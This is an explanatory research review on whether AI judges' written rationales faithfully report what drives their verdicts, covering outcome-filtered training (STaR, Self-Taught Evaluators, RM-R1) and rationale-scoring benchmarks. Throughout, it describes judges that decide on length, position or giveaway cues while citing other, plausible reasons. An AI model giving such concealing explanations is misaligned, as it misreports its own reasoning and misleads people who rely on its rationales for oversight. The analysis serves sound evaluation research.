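# Do AI judges' stated reasons show what drives their verdicts when training rewards only the verdict?

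## AI judges, their reasons, and what it means for a reason to be faithful

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates answers written by other models or by people. It takes a question and one or more answers and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a ranking or, very often, a choice of the better of two answers. Using a model this way is called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Most judges also write out reasons for the verdict, which are called the rationale.

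Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of language models as judges. In one example, a user asks for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. Assistant A says three times that the money supply will increase, while Assistant B explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, acted as judge. It wrote that A's answer was repetitive and lacked clear examples, and that B's was more helpful, relevant and detailed. Across thousands of comparisons, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Zheng and colleagues gave two main advantages of such judges: scale, and explainability, since a judge supplies an explanation along with its score. The second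 advantage depends on whether the explanation accurately describes what drove the verdict.

Judges have since come to be used well beyond chatbot comparisons. *FairJudge* (2026) describes them as a practical tool for benchmarks, where they stand in for human raters, and for training on preferences. In training, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward for another model, the policy, which learns to produce outputs that receive favourable verdicts. A judge used this way is a generative reward model. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes it from the older scalar reward model, which outputs a number with no reasons, and from an off-the-shelf model prompted to compare two answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges also assess autonomous agents and reasoning processes, and Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, name compliance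 monitoring as a high-stakes use. Few people will read individual rationales in a large benchmark or training run, but a compliance officer may have little other information when deciding whether to act on a judge's warning.

### Reasons before the verdict and reasons after it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A written explanation can therefore cause the verdict only if it comes first. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues uses this order, asking for a short explanation and then the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) describes an output format with the reverse order, which lists the selected response and then a concise reason.

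A rationale written before the verdict can cause it, but doesn't always. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain, even if the reasoning appears first in the text. They tested for this by cutting off a model's written reasoning partway and asking for the answer at once. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The model is old and the questions had nothing to do with judging, but the results show that the same model's written reasons can affect its answers much more on one task than on another.

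Post-hoc rationalization means writing reasons for a verdict that was already settled on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the verdict can still be faithful. For example, a judge might pick B because A contains an error, and then report that error. Writing the rationale first doesn't guarantee a full account, since something it leaves out may also have influenced the verdict.

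### Faithful and sound

A rationale is faithful if it reports what caused the verdict. It is sound if it gives good reasons for the verdict. A rationale can have either property without the other.

Suppose a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Answer A is one line long and gives cold air as the cause. Answer B is a full paragraph explaining that air pressure falls with altitude, which lets water boil at a lower temperature. B is right and A is wrong, but B is also longer. Four judges all choose B.

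| What caused the verdict | What the rationale cites | Faithful? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mistake about cold air | A's mistake about cold air | Yes | Yes |
| B's length | B's length | Yes | No |
| B's length | A's mistake about cold air | No | Yes |
| B's length | B's friendly tone | No | No |

The judge that decides by length and cites length is a poor judge with a useful rationale, because a reader can see the problem and discount the verdict. The judge that decides by length but cites A's mistake is far more troublesome. Its rationale may be word for word what the best judge would write. Everything it says about the two answers is true, and only the implied claim that the mistake drove the verdict is false. The two judges will disagree on some later question where the longer answer is wrong, and by then the reader has learned to trust the one that decides by length.

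An unfaithful rationale can also make a judge look worse than it is. If A's mistake had caused the verdict but the rationale had cited B's friendly tone, a reader would underrate a judge whose verdicts were dependable.

Length influences AI judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and inserted the reworded items ahead of the originals, which made the answers longer without adding information. Two judges of the time, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The study's standard prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the judge's evaluation.

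In another of their cases, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first. In one order, it praised the first answer for covering dress code and language. When the order was swapped, it praised the other answer for covering forms of address and eye contact. Each remark was accurate, but the texts had not changed, so differences between them cannot explain why the verdict changed. A single flip could be chance, but GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of a set of deliberately similar pairs.

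### Where the distinction comes from

The terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" come from research on explaining neural networks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew on earlier work to distinguish the two, which researchers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a court that receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the court may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never used.

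Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot check faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they rule out comparison with human-written reference explanations, which record what a model should have done. Practical usefulness is also poor evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when its prediction is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the nicer-looking highlights would go with the correct predictions, but the highlights would not show how the model reached those predictions.

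They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for assessing faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. AI judges' rationales should be assessed the same way. If length and accuracy both contributed to a verdict but the rationale cites only accuracy, it is partly faithful.

Plausibility also differs from soundness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct. Sound reasons must be true of the answers and relevant to their quality. If a judge invents an error in Answer A and describes it fluently, the stated reason is unsound but still plausible, at least to a reader who does not check the answer for the error.

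Psychologists had found a similar gap in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and nobody gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices from general theories about what would plausibly cause them, though they acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The lesson is still disputed, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused a decision process with its causes.

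### One word, several meanings

Research on AI judges uses "faithful" and its near-synonyms for at least four different things, and a result about one of them may not be evidence about the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness in the causal sense, and that meaning is still current. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and according to the thesis, different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

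Tapwal and colleagues show how far a proxy can drift from the definition. They write X for the evidence in the texts, r for the judge's ranking and e for its explanation, and treat an explanation as faithful when

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X).

In words, once the evidence is fixed, knowing the explanation does not change the odds of any ranking. This is an awkward condition for a rationale that comes first. If a judge writes somewhat different reasons on each run and its verdict follows them, then knowing the reasons does help to predict the verdict, and the condition fails in just the case where the reasons are doing their job. Tapwal and colleagues consider the condition too hard to verify directly and replace it with cue invariance. A cue, C, is a feature that should not affect the verdict, such as a label saying who wrote an answer. A judge is cue-invariant if changing C while X stays fixed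 alters neither the ranking nor φ(e), the measurable properties of the explanation:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X].

Cue invariance is desirable, but it is different from faithfulness. A judge that favours answers labelled "expert", and says so, gives a faithful rationale but fails the test because the label affects its verdicts. A judge can also pass while giving an unfaithful rationale, for example if it ignores the label and decides based on length but cites accuracy.

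Some researchers apply the word "faithful" to the judge itself. Marioriyad and colleagues say a faithful judge bases its verdicts only on the quality of the content and is open about what drove them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) likewise holds that a faithful judge should give the same verdict regardless of who wrote an answer or when. Both works report that judges seldom mention the labels that shift their verdicts, which is a finding about their explanations. But a judge that ignores the labels is only free of that bias, and it can still misreport everything else that drives its verdicts.

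A third meaning is logical consistency between reasons and verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg derive a version of it in which an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's own. One way to test this is to have people predict the output from the input and the explanation. A judge that lists the merits of Answer A and then picks B would fail. But a judge can easily pass even if its stated reasons didn't drive its verdict, as does the judge in the boiling-water example that goes by length but cites A's mistake.

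Finally, a judge's reasons can be compared with reference reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement between the two reasoning fidelity. In its example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason, while the reference credits its empathy. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term rationale consistency for the share of human experts' reasons that a judge recovers. In its example, two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compare two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the set that the experts preferred. o3 noted that the other set broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it recovered three of the experts' four points. o3-mini praised emojis and clear labelling and recovered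 none of the four.

These comparisons measure whether rationales are sound, but both groups also draw conclusions about what caused the verdicts. Lai and colleagues infer from one judge's many unsound rationales that it often bases its decisions on unreliable heuristics, and Wang and colleagues describe o3-mini as following surface cues. Either may be right, but both conclusions assume that the rationale gives the real basis of the verdict, which the comparison does not test. The missing product name could have swayed o3-mini even though its rationale focused on emojis. A judge could also reach its verdict based on length and still match every one of the experts' points in its rationale.

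From here on, "faithful" has only the causal meaning. Agreement with a reference rationale counts as evidence that a rationale is "sound", and a rationale is "consistent" if its reasons point to its final verdict, even if they didn't drive it.

### What could tie the reasons to the verdict

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a family of judges that write criteria and an evaluation before choosing between two answers, or solve the problem themselves first if it is one of mathematics or code. They present the resulting reasoning as highly interpretable. In the final stage of training, by reinforcement learning, the reward R depends on the judge's verdict, l̂, and the correct label, l:

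R = 1 if l̂ = l, and R = −1 otherwise.

The formula does not include the rationale, so all four judges of the boiling-water answers would earn the full reward, including the one that decided by length but praised B's tone. Other training methods use the same test as a filter, keeping a sampled rationale only if it ends in the correct verdict. Lai and colleagues describe relying on the verdict alone as the prevailing practice for generative reward models.

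Training that rewards only the verdict could still preserve some connection between the verdict and the stated reasons. If the verdict depends on the rationale, careless reasons should lead to more wrong verdicts, so the reward would indirectly discourage them. But if the verdict depends on length, or on anything else the model can detect before it starts writing, that indirect pressure is absent, and a rationale that cites accuracy gets the same reward as one that cites length.

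## How judges are trained on reasoning that reaches the correct verdict, and what the filter selects

To train a judge that explains itself, developers need pairs of answers with the better one labeled, and good reasons for each choice. Labels are plentiful, but Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* that training data for judges seldom includes reference critiques. Developers usually have a model write its own reasons and keep those that end in the correct verdict. This method comes from work on arithmetic and common-sense questions, and its inventors warned of weaknesses that matter a good deal for judges.

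### STaR, the original loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), started with a language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten questions with worked reasoning. They then ran a loop:

1. Show the model the worked examples and have it write a rationale and an answer for every question in the set.
2. Discard every rationale that ends in a wrong answer.
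3. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining ones, which means adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to write those rationales and answers.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

Step 2 is outcome filtering, and the loop is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It relies on the assumption, which Zelikman and colleagues state explicitly, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This may well hold on average, but nobody checks whether it holds for a particular rationale.

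The loop stalls on questions the model keeps getting wrong, because they never yield a rationale to train on. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to write a rationale for it, which makes the rationale label-conditioned. They then deleted the mark from the training example, so the model trained on the rationale as if it had found the answer unaided.

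Some of these rationales are very poor. One question asks where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be, and the marked answer is "center of town". The model wrote that the capital city is the location of the capital of a state, and concluded that the answer was the center of town. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps this rationale. The model produced a stranger one when the researchers left some of the marks on correct answers in the training data. A man is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the question asks where he might be. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", which was the correct option. Evidently the mark determined the answer, not the sentence about airports.

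The loop still improved the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. On common-sense questions with five options, the model reached 60.0% when trained on bare answers, 68.8% when trained on filtered rationales, and 72.5% when label-conditioned rationales were added. On addition it reached 89.5%, against 76.3% without rationales. Zelikman and colleagues take these gains as evidence that writing a rationale first improves the answers. They add that it is hard to tell how faithful any one rationale is, because the model could make a biased choice and then justify it with unbiased reasons.

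### The link to reinforcement learning

STaR is also a rough form of reinforcement learning. Write x for the question, r for the rationale, v for the answer the model gives and y for the correct one. The model first samples a rationale and then an answer, so its overall chance of giving answer v is

p(v | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(v | x, r).

Now give a reward of 1 if v = y and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights so that it earns more reward. It is the average, over sampled rationales and answers, of

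1(v = y) · ∇ log p(r, v | x).

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it filters out the wrong answers. Every correct answer counts equally, whatever its rationale contains. STaR simplifies the calculation by using only the model's most likely output for each question and making several updates on the same batch of data.

The logarithm splits into two parts, log p(r | x) + log p(v | x, r). Training on a correct example therefore makes the rationale more likely given the question, and the correct answer more likely given both. Because the second part includes the question as well as the rationale, the model can learn to get the answer directly from the question, without relying on the rationale.

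### Two warnings

Zelikman and colleagues also considered getting training examples for hard questions by sampling more often and at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They found that at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, many more correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless.

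Zelikman and colleagues also warn about questions that a model can easily get right by chance. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time and a simple word-association rule about 30% of the time. Binary decisions are worse because they yield many poor rationales with correct answers, and the paper leaves open how to filter those out.

A judge that picks the better of two answers makes a binary decision, and training recipes for judges typically use sampling temperatures of 0.7 or more. Current models write coherently at those temperatures, so their text may no longer drift into meaninglessness. The problem with binary decisions remains because it comes from having only two options.

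### The recipes for judges

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, adapted the loop to judges and removed the need for human labels. They took 20,582 questions that people had asked chatbots. For each one, a model wrote an ordinary answer, then a slightly different question and a good answer to that question. The first answer counts as the better one because the second responds to a question the user did not ask.

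The judge read each pair, in random order, and wrote 15 traces, each a rationale with a verdict, at a temperature of 0.7. Wang and colleagues kept one trace at random from those whose verdict matched the label, and dropped the pair if there were none. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the kept traces and repeated the process with the improved judge. Over five rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known winners, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. A version of GPT-4 scored 84.3%.

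No one scored the reasons at any stage. RewardBench and the other two benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used check only verdicts. The training example is picked at random from the traces that reach the correct verdict, so careful and careless rationales among them are equally likely to be picked.

In one published training example that passed the filter, a user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers say 35%, with the same steps and almost the same wording. The judge finds no errors in either and gives both full marks on four of five criteria. On the fifth, "contextual understanding", it gives A four points and B three, because A uses the term "percentage difference" and B the less precise "percentage calculation". The verdict is A, which matches the label. But the label presumably reflects how the pair was made, with B written for an altered question,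 and the two answers hardly differ in quality. If the judge had found a similar quibble with A and chosen B, the procedure would have discarded that trace and sampled another.

After five rounds of filtering, the judge's verdicts were still affected by the order of the answers, even though its prompt told it to ignore the order. The final judge was right 85.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 91.1% when it came second.

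Other teams have used the same filter with variations. Xu and colleagues applied it to 2.5 million training items, sampling four traces per item at a temperature of 0.9 and keeping one correct trace at random. To sharpen the verdicts, they also removed the rationale from a fixed share of the kept traces, which trained the judge to give verdicts without reasons. This may also strengthen the judge's tendency to reach a verdict directly from the answers, without using the reasons it states. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) combines the filter with a policy-gradient loss on the part of the output that states the verdict.

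#### Using the rejected traces as well

Filtering discards whatever a judge could learn from incorrect traces. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared training on only the kept traces with training that also uses the rejected ones. The second approach used direct preference optimization, which pairs a correct trace with an incorrect one for the same item and trains the judge to make the correct trace more likely relative to the incorrect one. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a large collection of general chat preferences.

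Training on kept traces alone made essentially no difference. The judge scored 67.4% on new pairs of the same kind, compared with 67.75% for the untrained model. Training on both kept and rejected traces raised the score to 73.9%. On RewardBench, which contains different kinds of questions, the judge trained on both scored 81.9%, compared with 77.8% for the untrained model.

A plausible explanation is that training on contrasting pairs cancels out what right and wrong traces have in common. If a judge calls the winner "clear and comprehensive" whether or not it has picked the right one, training on the kept traces makes it more likely to repeat the phrase, while training on contrasting pairs leaves that likelihood roughly unchanged. But traces are still preferred only for their verdicts, whether or not their rationales are honest.

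Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on label-conditioned rationales, which are written to fit a known verdict. It did as well as the contrast-trained judge on familiar kinds of pairs, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect this happened because the rationales were unlike what the judge would have written itself, rather than because the verdict was known in advance. Another of their results supports this explanation. When they started from GPT-4's traces, which had passed the ordinary filter with no label shown, the first judge also did poorly, scoring 62.9% on familiar pairs and 69.6% on RewardBench. Two more rounds of training on the judge's own traces raised those scores to 71.7% and 78.3%.

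#### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Before the RM-R1 judges are trained with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, they learn from stronger models, a stage called distillation. Chen and colleagues collected about 8,700 rationales for this stage. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict, mainly on harder chat questions. For those, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty rationale and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a corrected version. So on the items Claude got wrong, RM-R1 learned from label-conditioned rationales.

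Reinforcement learning followed, on about 64,000 pairs. For each pair the judge writes seven traces, and the training method compares each one's reward R with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes a trace more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If five of the seven verdicts are right, each of those five traces gets about +0.63 and each of the other two gets about −1.58. The five traces all get the same advantage, even if they give entirely different reasons and one of them contains an invented error.

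Chen and colleagues also trained a judge by reinforcement learning alone, without the distillation stage. On RewardBench, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8%, this judge scored 89.5%, and the full RM-R1 scored 91.4%. Rewarding verdicts therefore produced most of the gain in accuracy. Two further changes to the prompt account for part of the remaining gain.

In a case study on the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge without distillation preferred a tidy list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy the greatest weight and pointed out the doubtful symptoms. Chen and colleagues attribute this to what RM-R1 learned in distillation. This is a single case, but if they are right, RM-R1's good reasons come largely from imitating models that already wrote good reasons, and the verdict reward contributed little.

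### What the filter keeps

The effect of outcome filtering can be worked out exactly. Let x now be an item (a question and its two answers), y the label, r a rationale and v the verdict. By Bayes' rule, the rationales that pass the filter have the distribution

p(r | x, v = y) = p(r | x) · p(v = y | x, r) / p(v = y | x).

A rationale's share of the kept set is its original share, multiplied by how often it ends in the correct verdict and divided by the judge's overall accuracy on the item. This denominator is the same for every rationale. Whether the reasons are true, or had anything to do with the verdict, affects the rationale's share only if it changes how often the verdict is correct.

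In the boiling-water example, a judge that chose B because of A's mistake and a judge that chose B for its length could both cite the mistake in the same words. Their traces would then be identical training examples, so no procedure that uses only the text and the verdict could distinguish the two judges.

To put this in symbols, let c stand for whatever actually settled the verdict. The kept traces satisfy

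p(r, c | x, v = y) ∝ p(c | x) · p(r | x, c) · p(v = y | x, r, c).

If length settled the verdict before the judge began to write, the last factor does not depend on r. It is 1 when the longer answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The filter then leaves the middle factor, p(r | x, c), unchanged. This factor describes how the model explains verdicts it reached by length, so the kept set preserves whatever habits of explanation, honest or not, the model had before training.

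Suppose that of every 100 verdicts based on length, 97 come with a rationale that describes the longer answer as "more thorough" and 3 with one that gives length as the reason. All 100 pass the filter if the longer answer is correct and fail if it is wrong. The filter therefore leaves the 97-to-3 ratio unchanged, because it keeps rationales that give the real cause at the same rate as those that omit it.

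Before filtering, honest explanations probably don't outnumber dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues used the standard judging prompt, which tells the model to disregard length. If length drove the verdict anyway, the model is likely to write that the answer was "more thorough". The filter keeps that explanation when the verdict is correct, and the next judge learns to write the same way.

Honesty could affect the outcome only if the rationale can still influence the verdict. A judge that has just written that it prefers B for its length might then apply the instruction and change its verdict. The filter would favour or penalise such admissions according to whether the new verdicts were more accurate. If the verdict is already fixed, the filter has no effect on how the judge explains it.

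### Working through the numbers

The formula also shows that the filter can leave most of the bad reasoning in place. Suppose a judge writes 100 traces. In 60 of them it checks the decisive evidence, and it reaches the correct verdict in 90% of these. In the other 40 it relies on a surface feature, such as length or formatting, and it is correct in 70%. The filter keeps 54 traces from the first group and 28 from the second, so the share that rely on a surface feature falls only from 40% to 34% (28 of 82).

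The result depends almost entirely on how often bad reasoning happens to be right.

| How often the bad traces are right | Example | Their share before filtering | Their share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Faulty working in long addition | 40% | 0.7% |
| 50% | Choosing by position when the order is random | 40% | 27% |
| 70% | Choosing by a feature that often goes with quality | 40% | 34% |
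| 100% | Choosing by a giveaway in the data | 40% | 43% |

The case in the last row is plausible. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a popular preference dataset, mostly mathematics and code, the worse answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the better ones lacked. They removed that part. A judge trained on it could have been right every time by looking for the marker, regardless of what it wrote about the mathematics, and outcome filtering would have favoured it over a judge that checked the mathematics and sometimes made mistakes.

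The filter can also favor good reasoning only by a limited amount. No kind of rationale can be right more than 100% of the time, so none can increase its share by more than a factor of 1 / p(v = y | x). That factor is 1.22 for a judge that is right 82% of the time, as in the example, and 1.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate a judge is, the less the filter changes its reasons, and a very accurate judge trains on something close to a random sample of its own explanations.

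Repeating the process helps somewhat, because each round multiplies the odds of a surface trace by 70/90. If every new judge reproduced the kept mixture exactly and the accuracies stayed the same, five rounds would lower the share of surface traces from 40% to 16%. Among those that remained, the ratio of concealment to admission would still be 97 to 3.

The filter's effect varies by item. On any one item, a surface feature points to one answer, so the surface traces tend to be all right or all wrong together. On the 70% of items where the feature points to the right answer, every surface trace passes while a tenth of the careful ones fail, so the surface share rises to 43%. The filter removes surface traces only on the remaining 30% of items. Keeping one trace per item, as Wang and colleagues did, gives those items more weight and lowers the overall surface share from 34% to 30%.

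#### Sampling until something passes

On some items a judge can only guess, because the two answers are equally good or the difference is beyond its ability. If each guess has an even chance of being correct, sampling one trace per item would put half of these items into the training set. With four samples, 94% would have at least one correct trace and be included, and with 15, 99.997% would (1 − (1/2)^15). Repeated sampling is meant to keep hard items in the training set, but it also keeps these items, each with a confident rationale for a verdict that the judge reached by luck.

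*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a contract, decides whether it supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and quotes passages as evidence. The model reviews documents rather than comparing answers, but its training uses the same filter and does not inspect the rationale. On its first attempt, the model got 1,584 of 7,191 training items wrong. Another 32 samples for each of these produced at least one correct verdict on 1,248 of them, or 79%. Some of these successes will reflect real ability, since a model can fail once on an item it usually gets right, but the verdicts alone do not show which ones.

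Human annotators had marked the relevant passages in the contracts. The researchers kept these annotations hidden until training was over, then used them to check what the filter had let through. Of the 4,303 kept items whose verdict depended on a specific passage, 83.0% had a first passing trace that quoted at least one marked passage. In the other 17%, that trace reached the correct verdict without quoting any. When the researchers chose among the passing traces using an automatic check that the quotations appear in the contract, the share that quoted a marked passage rose to 90.0%.

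So most of the kept rationales were sound by this measure, which is better than the worst case the formula allows. However, the test is lenient, because one relevant quotation is enough to pass. It also checks only soundness, so a model can pass by quoting the right clause after reaching its verdict in some other way, for instance from the wording of the statement. The same 17 statements recur for every contract, and a rule that used only the statement got 65.9% of the verdicts right.

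#### Whether reinforcement learning does better

Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that training only on reasoning that reaches the correct verdict reduces how much a model gains by giving up a shortcut. Suppose that a robust feature always gives the right verdict and that a trivial one, the shortcut, usually agrees with it. If the two disagree more often among the failures than among the successes, a data set of successes contains too few disagreements, and a model that imitates it gains little by giving up the shortcut. As a made-up example, suppose 80% of cases pass the filter, and the features disagree in 5% of those and 50% of the rest, which is 14% of all cases. Giving up the shortcut then improves the model's accuracy by 5 percentage points on the filtered data, but by 14 points under reinforcement learning, which covers all the cases.

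The argument is valid, but it applies less to judges than it may seem. With 15 attempts per item, the filter discards very few items, so most of the cases where the shortcut fails stay in the training set with a trace that reaches the correct verdict. More importantly, the proof covers only verdicts, since its models map an item to a choice and write no reasons. Reinforcement learning may well be better at getting a judge to stop relying on length. But when a verdict still depends on length, rewarding correctness does no more than the filter did to make the judge's stated reasons mention it.

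Reinforcement learning and outcome filtering differ on items where the judge can only guess. Reinforcement learning makes a phrase more likely when the guess is right and less likely when it is wrong, so the changes cancel out on average. Outcome filtering doesn't penalize phrases that lead to wrong guesses, so the judge learns to imitate its lucky ones.

### Where the reasoning has to be right

For some tasks, the assumption behind STaR is close to true. When the task was adding numbers, Zelikman and colleagues found that an error in the written working was extremely likely to produce a wrong sum. No surface feature of two five-digit numbers reveals their total, and a guess will almost never be right. Working that passes the filter is therefore nearly always correct, as in the first row of the table. The model cannot easily find the sum any other way, so the working probably also produced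 the answer. For this task, the filter favours reasons that are both sound and faithful, without anyone reading them.

The improvement may extend to less clear-cut tasks. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 online workers to rank rationales for common-sense questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the earlier one. This is evidence that the rationales became more convincing, and perhaps sounder, but it cannot show whether they became more faithful. Even in mathematics, on school word problems, when the trained model's solution was much shorter than the reference solution, it had typically reached the right number by accident, despite mistakes in its reasoning.

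It is easier to pick the correct one of two mathematical answers by luck than to solve the problem by luck. RM-R1 solves a mathematical problem itself before it compares the two answers, but its reward depends only on its choice between A and B. A judge that gets the solution wrong and has to guess will still choose correctly half the time. If 40% of the traces contain a wrong solution, keeping only those with correct verdicts reduces that share to 27%, whereas keeping only those with the correct numerical answer would remove nearly all of them.

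Mahan and colleagues estimated how much a judge needs its reasons by comparing it with a judge trained to give only verdicts. On new pairs of the kind used in training, the two judges scored about the same on general chat, between 73% and 74%. On problems in mathematics, code and logic, the judge without reasons scored slightly higher, at around 94% against 90.2%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, which were unlike the training data, the judge that wrote reasons scored much higher, at 87.2% against 70.8%. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. A judge they trained to give only verdicts scored 90.9% on RewardBench, almost level with RM-R1's 91.4%, but it scored lower than RM-R1 on two other benchmarks, with 75.4% against 79.1% on one and 65.9% against 73.0% on the other.

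Written reasons therefore do contribute to verdicts, mostly on unfamiliar material. But the filter operates on the training items, where a judge can learn to reach the correct verdict without its reasons. Once it has, a bad rationale no longer makes a wrong verdict more likely. A judge needs its reasons most at the beginning. Before any training, Mahan and colleagues' model got 52.25% of the chat comparisons right when it answered directly, barely better than chance, and 67.75% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over several attempts. At that stage, the filter can to some extent select reasoning that works, but it loses this ability as the judge learns to do without the reasoning.

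## Training comparisons that score the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts

If a judge settles its verdict before it starts to write, rewarding it for correct verdicts should barely change the way it explains them. This prediction comes from a formula, and to test it, researchers have to score the judge's reasons before and after training, and train a second copy that is also rewarded for its reasons.

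In February 2026, two groups published training comparisons that score a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (not the group behind *Self-Taught Evaluators*) published *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, and Lai and colleagues published *R-Align*. Both groups found that rewarding only verdicts can make a judge's reasons worse than before training, and that adding a reward for reasons improves them.

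### Two ways to score a rationale

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of answers and explained their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into short items, each describing one concrete fault that a reader can find in the answers, and dropped remarks such as "Response 1 is better". The benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, averaging 4.4 items per comparison.

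The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second model compares the judge's list with the experts' list, in a procedure called MetaJudge. It gives each possible match a score between 0 and 1, depending on how fully the judge's reason makes the expert's point, and each reason can count towards only one point. Let S_k be the highest total score that the matching allows on comparison k, and H_k the number of expert items. Rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that the judge recovers:

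RC = (1/N) · Σ_k S_k / H_k.

The one-to-one rule stops a judge from earning several matches with one broad remark, such as "A has many mistakes".

In one example, a user asked for a story with characters from the Naruto series, and two models preferred answer B to answer A. The experts had listed three faults in A: it gave a dragon the same name as one of the main characters, strayed from the request and barely described the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that A "has a Hinata dragon" and that B had a better plot. That earned 0.25 for the first fault and nothing for the others, so its score was 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 named all three faults and scored 100%. A benchmark that checks only verdicts would give the two models the same score on this item.

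Wang and colleagues tested 19 models this way, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. In the advertisement example, o3 recovered three of the four points and o3-mini recovered none. Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini's rationale consistency was also almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two models had similar accuracy.

Wang and colleagues call this gap "deceptive alignment", which is misleading. In AI safety research, the term usually means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Here it means only that a judge reaches the right verdict but gives the wrong reasons. Rationale consistency, despite its name, measures whether the judge's reasons are sound.

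Lai and colleagues use a yes-or-no measure. For each comparison they have a reference rationale. A grading model picks out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error or a broken instruction, and checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names them. A vague remark fails, and so does a different reason for the same verdict. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails:

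S-Corr = (correct verdicts with a failed rationale) / (all correct verdicts).

They also report a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons on which the judge's verdict is right and its rationale passes. It equals accuracy × (1 − S-Corr), where S-Corr is the share of correct verdicts with failing rationales. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, was right on 74.1% of HelpSteer3 comparisons and had an S-Corr of 40.0%, so its fidelity score was 44.5%.

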